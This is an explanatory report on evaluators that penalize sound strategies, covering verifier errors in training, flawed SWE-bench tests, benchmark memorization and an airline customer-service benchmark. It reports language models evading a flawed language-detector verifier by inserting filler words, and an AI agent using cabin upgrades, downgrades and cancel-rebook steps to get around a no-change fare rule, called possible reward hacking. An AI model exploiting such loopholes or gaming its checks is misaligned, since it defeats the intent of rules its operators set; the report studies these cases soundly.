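# When evaluators penalize sound strategies because they misunderstand the environment

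## What it means to penalize a sound strategy

An evaluator penalizes a sound strategy when it gives a low score to behavior that serves the goal because it misunderstands the situation. The evaluator may be a person, a test suite, a program that compares answers with a key, or an AI model acting as judge. Developers use these scores to measure what an AI system can do and to train it, so a mistaken penalty can distort a measurement or train the behavior out of the system. Psychologists and biologists have argued over similar cases, in which people or animals seemed to choose badly but the researchers may have misunderstood the task.

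In a constructed example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a river. The direct route uses a bridge that the robot knows is closed, so it takes a 10-minute detour. The evaluator believes that the bridge is open and that the direct trip takes 4 minutes. If the robot had tried the bridge, it would have spent 8 minutes driving to the barrier and back, and then 10 on the detour.

| | Detour | Bridge | Verdict on the detour |
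|---|---|---|---|
| In the evaluator's picture | 10 min | 4 min | 6 minutes wasted |
| In the real environment | 10 min | 18 min | 8 minutes saved |

The evaluator is right about the goal and the length of the detour, but wrong about what would have happened on a route the robot did not take. To call a strategy wasteful, an evaluator has to estimate what the alternatives would have achieved. A record of the actual trip does not contain that information, so the estimate has to come from the evaluator's assumed model of what is possible, what follows from each action, and what a good answer looks like.

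A strategy is sound if it serves the stated goal, within the stated rules, in the environment as it really is and given what the agent could know. A robot that saved time by driving through a garden it had orders to avoid would have an unsound strategy because it broke the rules. If workers had reopened the bridge a minute earlier without telling anyone, the detour would have been 6 minutes slower than the bridge but still sound. Psychologists and philosophers dispute whether strategies should be judged by their fit with the environment at all, but that standard is adequate for this delivery example.

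### Two models of one task

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have a notation for this. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe a task by a model that contains the starting state, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The robot plans with its own model, $M^R$. A human observer judges the plan with another, $M^H$. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in that model. The robot's plan looks wrong to the observer when

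$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}.$$

This means the plan is the best one in the robot's model but has a higher cost than the best one in the observer's model. For the detour, the left side is 10 = 10 and the right side is 10 > 4.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, Fetch picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A person who does not know about the balance problem expects only three actions, so the tuck looks like a wasted step.

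For this report, the definition also needs to require that the robot's model is correct. If the bridge is actually open and the robot has an old map, every number in the formula stays the same, but the robot really has wasted 6 minutes and the evaluator is right to mark it down. Chakraborti and colleagues had a different aim, to compute explanations that bring the observer's model closer to the robot's. They allow that the observer may argue back and get the robot's model changed instead.

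Complete correctness would be too much to ask, since no agent has a perfect model of anything. It is enough that the two plans under comparison change places. Let $\rho$ be the plan the evaluator would have preferred and $M^T$ the true environment. Then the evaluator's preference is mistaken when

$$C(\pi, M^T) < C(\rho, M^T) \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M^H) > C(\rho, M^H).$$

For the robot, 10 < 18 but 10 > 4. This version also no longer requires the strategy to be the best possible. The detour would still be a better choice than the bridge even if there were a 9-minute ferry that the robot couldn't have known about.

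A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), separates the person's model of the robot from the person's model of their own abilities. It defines a plan's explicability as how close the plan comes to what the observer expects. In one of the book's illustrations, a robot with an outstretched arm takes a longer path to its goal because the arm might hit a wall on the straight path. The observer, who has not thought about the arm, finds the longer path inexplicable. An evaluator that assumes a false model is in much the same position. Its scores are meant to measure quality but measure explicability instead. The two differ exactly where the agent knows something that the evaluator does not, and one remedy is for the agent to explain what the evaluator is missing.

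### Where the disagreement comes from

A low score for a strategy that works can have four different sources, and they call for different responses.

The evaluator may be wrong about how the environment works, as with the bridge. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a small example from training AI agents on human choices. A person watches a robot on a grid and wants it to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers a path toward the left edge, away from the treasure, to a path that heads toward the treasure.

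Such a mistake can be hard to work around. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and one to an unsafe end state, and a supervisor who believes each switch does what the other does. The supervisor will reject any reward that gets the agent to press the correct switch, because in the supervisor's model that switch leads to the unsafe state. They use the example to prove that for some tasks, no reward function both looks right to the person and produces what the person wants. The example depends on the agent being unable to act once it reaches an end state, so the reward has to attach to pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would avoid the problem here, but evaluators who score individual steps do not have that option.

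Sometimes the evaluator cannot see what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who rates behavior from partial observations and fills the gaps with a belief about the rest. If the behavior was worth more than the person estimates, the difference is an underestimation error; if it was worth less, an overestimation error. Suppose that the robot's evaluator sees the route and the clock but not the river, and measures value in minutes saved compared with the bridge. The true value of the detour is 8. An evaluator who gives probability $p$ to the bridge being open expects

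$$-6p + 8(1 - p) = 8 - 14p.$$

When $p$ is 1/2, the detour still earns a credit of 1 minute. The estimate turns negative once $p$ passes 4/7, or about 57%. When $p$ is 1, the estimate is −6 minutes, which is 14 minutes too low. So missing information does not by itself produce a penalty, and an evaluator who allows for what they cannot see may still get the sign right.

Another evaluator may expect only one form of solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking in AI training, gives the example of a program that compares strings of characters, which may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are the same number. The equivalent for the robot would be a test that checks whether it passed a sensor on the bridge, because whoever wrote the test thought of only one way across. Such an evaluator is mistaken about what counts as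 a good answer, but it need not have any false belief about the river.

Finally, the evaluator may want something different. Suppose the detour runs through a quiet residential street, and the evaluator would rather have late parcels than robots there. The low score then correctly reflects what the evaluator wants. The disagreement is about goals, so cases like this fall outside the subject of this report. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey of training on human judgments, similarly separates evaluators who pursue the wrong goals from those who lack the time, information or ability to judge well.

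False beliefs are harder to distinguish from goals in data than in theory. In the grid example, an agent that knew the grid and assumed that the person knew it too would mistake the person's false belief for a goal, concluding that the person greatly values the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point with chess, where a person may keep choosing games in which the opponent loses the queen only because they expect this to lead to a win.

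### How scores are used in testing and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems or follow one system over time. In reinforcement learning, the score is also used to change the system. The system tries something and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm then makes behavior with a high reward more likely and behavior with a low reward less likely.

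The reward can come from a verifier, a program or model that checks each answer and returns 1 or 0. Developers commonly use verifiers for mathematics and programming, where answer keys or tests exist. For qualities that no program can easily check, such as helpfulness, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper and colleagues divide into three steps. First, people evaluate sample outputs from the system, often by picking the better of two. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those evaluations. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

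Any of these evaluators can make two kinds of error. A false rejection, which papers call a false negative, marks a correct answer or sound strategy as wrong. A false acceptance, or false positive, marks a wrong answer or bad strategy as right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also separates random errors, which affect correct answers regardless of their content, from systematic ones, which depend on the question or on some property of the answer, such as its format. A mistaken assumed model tends to produce systematic errors, as when an evaluator who wrongly believes the bridge is open marks down every detour.

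The same program is often used both to test a system and to train it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that the verifiers that supply rewards for mathematical reasoning also produce the benchmark accuracy figures that developers report. A false rejection on a benchmark only makes the system look worse than it is, whereas the same error in training changes what the system does next.

The arithmetic of a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, shows how. The system answers one question several times, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

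$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes that response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the question asks for half of one, and the four answers are "1/2", "1/2", "0.5" and "2". A correct verifier returns 1, 1, 1, 0, so $A_i$ is about +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. A verifier that accepts only the characters "1/2" returns 1, 1, 0, 0, so the values are +1, +1, −1, −1. The answer "0.5" is then penalized as much as "2", and the penalty applies to the whole response, including any correct working. If all four answers had been "0.5", this verifier would have returned 0 for each, and the system would have learned nothing from the question.

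Egashira and colleagues trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, right or wrong. At first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Then one model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese, and the other, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than they would have with a correct verifier. The researchers describe this verifier as an extreme case, and the models had an easy way around it. When a verifier rejects everything in some domain, models have no way around it and can learn nothing from it in that domain.

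False acceptances can be worse than false rejections. In the same experiments, a verifier that rewarded any answer containing the word "python" drove accuracy close to zero, while false rejections mostly delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi's explanation is that false rejections remove learning signal, whereas false acceptances can reward wrong behavior. They add that false rejections by ordinary rule-based checkers have also lowered models' final accuracy.

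With human feedback, a mistaken judgment can spread further, because the reward model learns to imitate it and then applies it to outputs that no person has looked at. Suppose the delivery robot is trained this way by raters who all believe the bridge is open. Before training, it makes each delivery in 10 minutes but scores poorly, because the raters think its route wastes 6 minutes. After training, it heads for the bridge and each delivery takes 18 minutes. The raters would soon notice if they timed the deliveries, but if they only compared planned routes with a map, they would record an improvement, from 6 wasted minutes to none. The robot would also stop logging the 10-minute trips from which they could have discovered their mistake.

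## Coding tests that reject working fixes

SWE-bench is one of the most widely used benchmarks of how well AI models repair software. Its tasks are real problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each task, a user reported a problem (an issue) and a programmer submitted a code change that fixed it (a pull request). The AI model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change, called a patch.

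SWE-bench evaluates a model's patch with tests that the model never sees. These tests come from the original pull request, since programmers usually add tests along with a fix. Some fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that a patch has not broken anything else. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes all of them.

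Wrongful rejections mostly come from the tests that fail on the old code. The programmer wrote these tests to confirm a fix they already had, so a test might call a function by the name the programmer had just given it or check for the exact wording of a new error message. This does no harm inside the project, which needs only one fix. But the benchmark runs the same tests on patches from many AI models, and a patch can fix the problem without using that name or wording.

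OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The developers decided, in a discussion that AI models cannot see, to retire the setting. The test requires a warning with their exact wording, so a patch that only made the setting work would fail.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. They marked 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. That figure is probably too high, because one developer's objection was enough to mark a task. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed the review. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 33.2% on this set, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also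 rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to removing harder tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on the 500 tasks had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. The company took the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct fix does not need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions the task description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

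The example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams of program structure to show the type hints that programmers write next to their variables. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, but the test file imports the function by name. If a patch does the same work under another name, the import fails before any test in the file runs, and the model gets the same score as if it had done nothing.

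The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds the solutions of

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p.$$

When $a$ is a multiple of $p$, $x = 0$ solves $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$, but the issue reports that the function leaves this solution out. For $n = 5$, $a = 17^2$ and $p = 17$, it should return 0 and doesn't. A model can fix this by adding a check for that case. But the original pull request resolved three issues, and the tests cover all of them even though the description mentions only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

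Even if the SymPy tests are meant to set a larger goal, a patch that fixes only the reported issue is still sound, because the description doesn't mention the other two. Other tasks have the same mismatch. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared all 500 pull requests with their issues by hand and found 12 that resolved several issues where the task stated only one.

### What 59.4% means for the whole benchmark

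The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It corresponds to 82 tasks, of which 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other problems. If $q$ is the share of flawed tasks among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit, the share in the whole benchmark is

$$\frac{82 + 362q}{500}.$$

With $q = 0$ this comes to 16.4%, so if the engineers judged correctly, at least about 16% of the benchmark is flawed. With $q = 10\%$ the flawed share would be about 24%. For the whole set to reach 59.4%, around 215 of the tasks that o3 solved consistently would also have to be flawed. A model can pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering what the test requires, but is unlikely to do so consistently on that many tasks.

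OpenAI chose the audited tasks because a model had failed them, and unfair tests cause failures, so the sample was bound to overrepresent such tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also raises this objection, noting that such a sample can show how tests go wrong, but that estimating a rate for the full benchmark would require a representative one. Wang and colleagues' data on 131 AI agents show the size of the effect. Of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, 41.2% had a pull request that did not match the issue, compared with 5.7% of tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

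### Models that remember the original fix

A test that requires an unstated detail is easier to pass for a model that saw the original fix in training. This can happen with SWE-bench because its tasks come from public code, which AI companies also use for training. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, has tests that need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

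OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task text, for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini gave the description and the exact code change from the task's identifier alone.

Suppose two models each write a working fix for all 500 tasks. The first works out every fix itself and never matches the details that the 82 flawed tasks require, so it scores 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The second has memorized the original fixes for half of the flawed tasks and reproduces them, so it scores 459, or 91.8%. The scores differ by about 8 points although both models fixed everything. A company choosing between them by score would pick the second, and might be disappointed by its work on code that isn't on the internet.

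The real gap is probably smaller, because independent fixes sometimes match. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a model that passes such a test may have recalled the detail from training, guessed it, or inferred it from the surrounding code. A pass is therefore weak evidence of memory unless other evidence supports that explanation, as the written reasoning did in the Django case.

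OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. Its longer descriptions also list requirements and the names of functions that the tests will call, which should have prevented cases like the pylint one. The best models went from solving 23.3% of the tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation.

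An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes this as about 30%. Unlike the February figure, that estimate is a share of the whole benchmark, but it leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

The 30% includes tasks whose tests check too little and can pass an incomplete fix, so it is not a rate of false rejections. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The other flawed tasks have tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out something the tests require, or descriptions that mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue.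 The instructions call for one space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Scale AI has since revised the benchmark, repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). This 66% is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but about half of the 480 tasks had defects in the grading software or its setup, such as test runs that covered a whole project and ran out of memory. The tests required something unstated in 141 tasks and contradicted the description in another 15. These 156 tasks make up 21% of the benchmark.

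One of the 141 tasks requires a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the scanner should use the name of its folder. Two AI systems did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepts only "Sample" because the original fix removes the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues added that detail to the instructions without changing the test, and all five systems they tried then solved the task, which none had solved before. Of the 27 repairs of this kind for which they give figures, 18 were to tasks that every system had failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. Since the hidden tests had not changed, the models had apparently lacked information rather than skill. On the revised benchmark, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, solves 99.4% of the tasks.

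### How the estimates compare

Before these audits, Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmark tests, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. This was partly because the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, had accepted all the original fixes. Their acceptance is good evidence that the original fixes work, but it doesn't show whether the tests would accept a different working fix. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed".

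Aggarwal and Hu measured false rejections more directly. They had two AI models read each task's description and tests, and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks that people had already classified, the models together caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro.

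| Estimate | Benchmark | Tasks counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier | Verified | Flawed in any way | 5–10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Verified | Pull request does not match the issue | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | Serious flaws, audited tasks only | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | Tests require unstated details | 23% |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro | Unstated or contradictory requirements | 21% |
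| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | Broken in any way | 27–34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | Tests require unstated details | 35% |

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Wang and colleagues looked for mismatches between a pull request and its issue, relying largely on what the programmers had written about them. They found only one task whose tests require an exact wording that the issue doesn't specify. Their 13.6% also includes a few tasks that the mismatch makes easier, because an earlier pull request had already done part of the work.

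An experiment gives the 23% some support. Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches that had failed the flagged tasks, had an AI model loosen only the test requirements that the task description did not support, and retested the patches. Of these, 61% passed. Looser tests will let more patches through even if the original tests were fair, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of failed patches passed, and most of the ones the researchers inspected had missed a case that the original test rightly checked. Some of the 61% are presumably wrong in the same way. If all of the 61% were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

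In one of the flagged tasks, the description suggests a different folder from the one the test requires. A user asked pylint to stop storing data in its own folder and follow a common standard, and named the standard's data folder. The original fix used the cache folder instead, and the test accepts only that folder. All of the top 30 systems failed. With the loosened test, all 30 patches pass, including at least one that uses the folder the user named. However, the loosened test would also accept some folders that the issue gives no reason to use.

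### Tests that accept broken fixes

The same benchmarks also accept wrong fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens tests, in part by generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests that catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, or about 20%. The researchers had first checked their new tests by hand, and in 53 of the 500 tasks they found new tests tied to particular behavior of the original fix. They revised or removed these tests, which would have rejected more working fixes on a benchmark that already rejected too many.

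In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by writing each new test from the task description. They kept a test only if the original fix passed it, and a second AI agent removed tests that went beyond the description. By this standard, 7.6% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro violated a task requirement. The first figure is well below the 20% from SWE-ABS, but the patches came from different AI systems and the criterion for a violation was stricter.

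Removing false acceptances lowers the score of the model that Yao and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified from 80.5% to 74.4%. Crediting every patch that passed the loosened tests would raise the scores of the top 30 systems by 7 to 12 points. These figures can't be subtracted from each other because they describe different systems and the second is an upper limit. Even if the two errors were the same size, the benchmark would still favor systems that often write incomplete fixes over those that often write unusual but correct ones.

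Maintainers often reject AI-written patches that pass the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 original human fixes that the projects had once accepted. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for that approval rate, METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

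Only some of these are false acceptances. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the proportion may be different now.

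METR also looked for false rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). That rate is hard to reconcile with the other audits, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 18%. The maintainers were also judging whether they would merge a patch, which is a stricter standard than whether it fixes the bug. They rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted, so they could easily have rejected working AI patches too.

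## The airline agent that found a permitted route

Success is harder to check in customer service than in a coding task, where people can see whether the bug is gone. The right outcome depends on what a company wants its rules to achieve, and benchmark designers have to decide that in advance. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had failed an airline task by helping the customer in a way that the written policy appeared to allow. Anthropic described this behavior as legitimate in one document and as exploiting a loophole in another.

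### How the benchmark scores an agent

The task belongs to τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older benchmark from which its airline section derives. The AI model plays an airline's service agent. It receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a fictional database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state the task's author expected. The agent scores 1 if the two are identical and it has told the customer everything the task requires, and 0 otherwise.

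This method assumes that each task has only one correct outcome. To ensure that, Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's preferences into the instructions, such as which card to pay with. They then ran GPT-4 Turbo as the agent and revised the instructions until they saw no remaining ambiguity. But GPT-4 Turbo solved only about 32% of the finished airline tasks, so its attempts were unlikely to reveal every outcome a stronger agent could reach. The researchers acknowledge that relying on this model may have biased the tasks.

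They also warn that a score of 1 might not be sufficient for success, since an agent could make the right change without asking the customer to confirm it. This warning covers only false acceptances. They still treat a score of 1 as necessary, so a sound strategy that leaves the database in a different state counts as a failure.

### What Claude Opus 4.5 did

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a conversation with a distressed customer who has a basic economy ticket and wants to fly two days later. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark's expected response is a refusal.

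The model's written reasoning starts from the same rule, then moves to the rule on cabins, under which all reservations, "including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". A cabin change alone would not help this customer, but the ban on changing flights would no longer apply once the ticket was in economy or business class. The model therefore chose to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights, noting that this would cost the customer more. The benchmark scored the result as a failure.

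According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the model repeatedly found such workarounds without being told to look for them. Sometimes it cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In a variant of the upgrade route, it moved the ticket back to the cheaper cabin afterward. Anthropic attributes the behavior to empathy. When a customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking".

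Anthropic then made a corrected version of the airline section and reported scores on both:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 points |

Opus 4.5 is level with Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, on the original tasks but leads it by 10 points on the corrected ones. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and their grading, so the loopholes account for only some of the increase. The system card leaves the airline section out of its main results table and reports it in a footnote, which gives the original score as 67.9% instead of 70.1%. Anthropic recommends against using this section to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

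### Good service or a loophole

The written rules allow each step of the upgrade route. The customer pays the difference in fare, and the policy requires the agent to get explicit consent before changing a booking. If the customer keeps the economy ticket, they have the same flexibility as other economy passengers, at the same price.

Yao and colleagues, who created the benchmark, also seem to approve of looking for another way to help. In their paper's opening example, an agent tells a customer that a basic economy ticket can't be changed. Because the customer booked it less than 24 hours earlier, the agent offers to cancel it and book a new one. The paper presents this as the behavior they want to test for. So in their view, the ban on changes doesn't oblige an agent to leave the customer on the original flight when another rule permits an alternative.

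Opus 4.5 also stopped using loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to state its aim of preventing any path to a modification. The model apparently followed whichever wording it was given, including the stricter one. A human employee might have guessed the stricter rule without being told, though, and according to the system card, the model's behavior conflicted with the policy's apparent intent.

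The argument that this is a loophole is clearest in the variant with a downgrade. Suppose that on both dates a basic economy ticket costs \$120 and an economy ticket costs \$170. A customer who upgrades and changes flights has paid \$170 for an economy ticket. If the agent then moves the ticket back to basic economy and the airline refunds the \$50, the customer has a \$120 basic economy ticket for the new date and has paid nothing for a change that the airline doesn't offer on that ticket.

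The same reasoning would undo other rules. Under the 2024 policy, a basic economy passenger can cancel after the first 24 hours only if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if the passenger bought insurance and has a qualifying reason. Business passengers can always cancel. An agent could therefore upgrade a passenger to business, cancel the trip and refund the money. The limits on cancellation would then stop only passengers who couldn't temporarily pay for a business ticket. No airline is likely to want this, so the permission to change cabins was probably not meant to lift every restriction on the original ticket.

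The policy also forbids agents to provide procedures that come from neither the customer nor the tools. A strict reader could count upgrading in order to change flights as one. Some tasks are designed specifically to test refusal. In the copy of τ²-bench on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, the stated purpose of one airline task is to check that the agent refuses a forbidden cancellation even if the customer says it was approved. The agent does not see the tasks' stated purposes.

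The upgrade is easier to defend when the customer keeps and pays for the better ticket than when the agent reverses it. In the announcement, Anthropic calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way. The system card, a less promotional document, describes the same route as "a policy-compliant path to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent".

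### What would settle the question

Whether the upgrade is acceptable depends on why the airline forbids changes. If the airline wants people to pay for flexibility, a customer who upgrades to economy has paid for it. If it wants basic economy passengers to stay on the flights they booked, the upgrade defeats the rule's purpose. The airline might also want its agents to refuse such requests even when an exception would do no harm, because exceptions are hard to supervise.

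The airline's practice would be good evidence of its intentions. If it sold the upgrade as a way to change flights, an agent who gave the answer that τ²-bench scores as correct would turn away a customer the airline is willing to serve. According to NerdWallet's travel guide *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin*, United customers can't change a basic economy ticket without cancelling it, but they can cancel for a partial credit. That resembles Opus 4.5's route of cancelling and rebooking, except that United's customers lose part of what they paid.

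An unsure employee could also ask a supervisor. The airline in τ²-bench has no supervisor, fare brochure or record of past decisions, and its policy lists rules mostly without reasons. The agent can transfer the customer to a human, but the policy allows this only when the agent can't handle the request with its own actions. The agent has no way to ask the airline a question and then continue with the request.

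The agent can ask the customer, but then its score depends on the customer's answer. Suppose two agents explain the upgrade and offer it. One customer accepts, so the database changes and the agent fails. The other finds the upgrade too expensive and keeps the original ticket, so the agent passes. Both agents read the policy the same way, and if that reading was wrong, only one of them failed for it.

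### Errors in the older airline tasks

Other failures in the airline tasks are easier to judge, because the answer key contradicts the policy. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the original τ-bench done for Amazon, describes a task in which a customer has a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key requires the agent to send a \$150 certificate. The agent therefore passes only if it breaks the policy by sending the certificate.

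The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests AI agents, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its benchmark page as having known faults in their grading or specification. HAL also runs a cleaned version with the other 26.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reached a similar number by reading the logs of 13 models. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and that more capable agents failed more often. The second pattern is a useful warning sign because better agents should do better on a task that is merely difficult. After checking each task by hand, they judged 25 of the 50 to be flawed. Eight had ambiguous instructions, eight had errors in the database or grading, and nine had answer keys that required the agent to do something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket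 without a valid reason.

The researchers scored reliability with a measure called pass^5, the chance that an agent solves a task five times in a row, averaged over the tasks. For task $i$, with $c_i$ successes in $n_i$ attempts, they estimate it as

$$\text{pass}^5 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{5}}{\binom{n_i}{5}},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. With exactly five attempts, a task counts only if the agent succeeds every time. The average over the 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained after the exclusions. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated this kind of reliability by nearly half.

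Since they removed exactly half of the tasks, the average on the removed half must have been

$$2 \times 20.8\% - 40.0\% = 1.6\%.$$

The agents almost never solved those tasks reliably. But the researchers started their search with tasks that agents had failed, and removing such tasks raises the average even if some of them are hard but not broken. We also can't predict from the 40.0% how the agents would do if someone repaired the other 25 tasks.

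The Amazon audit, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own, is better evidence that these tasks are flawed. Both groups flagged the same 20 tasks and cleared the same 21, agreeing on 41 of the 50. If each group had flagged as many tasks as it did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 25. The number of flawed tasks is between 20, counting only those both groups flagged, and 29, counting those that either did.

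These errors can also distort research that uses the scores. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' actions with reference solutions on the original airline tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4, each mismatch in the number of actions that change the database cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for actions that only look something up. They concluded that agents need safeguards before making changes, and built a system that asks the user to confirm each one. However, when the expected answer is a refusal, the scoring program treats any change as a failure, whether the agent made a mistake or found a sound way to help. Part of the 96% therefore comes from how the benchmark scores changes. Asking for confirmation would not have prevented Opus 4.5's failing score, since a customer who wants to change flights would presumably say yes.

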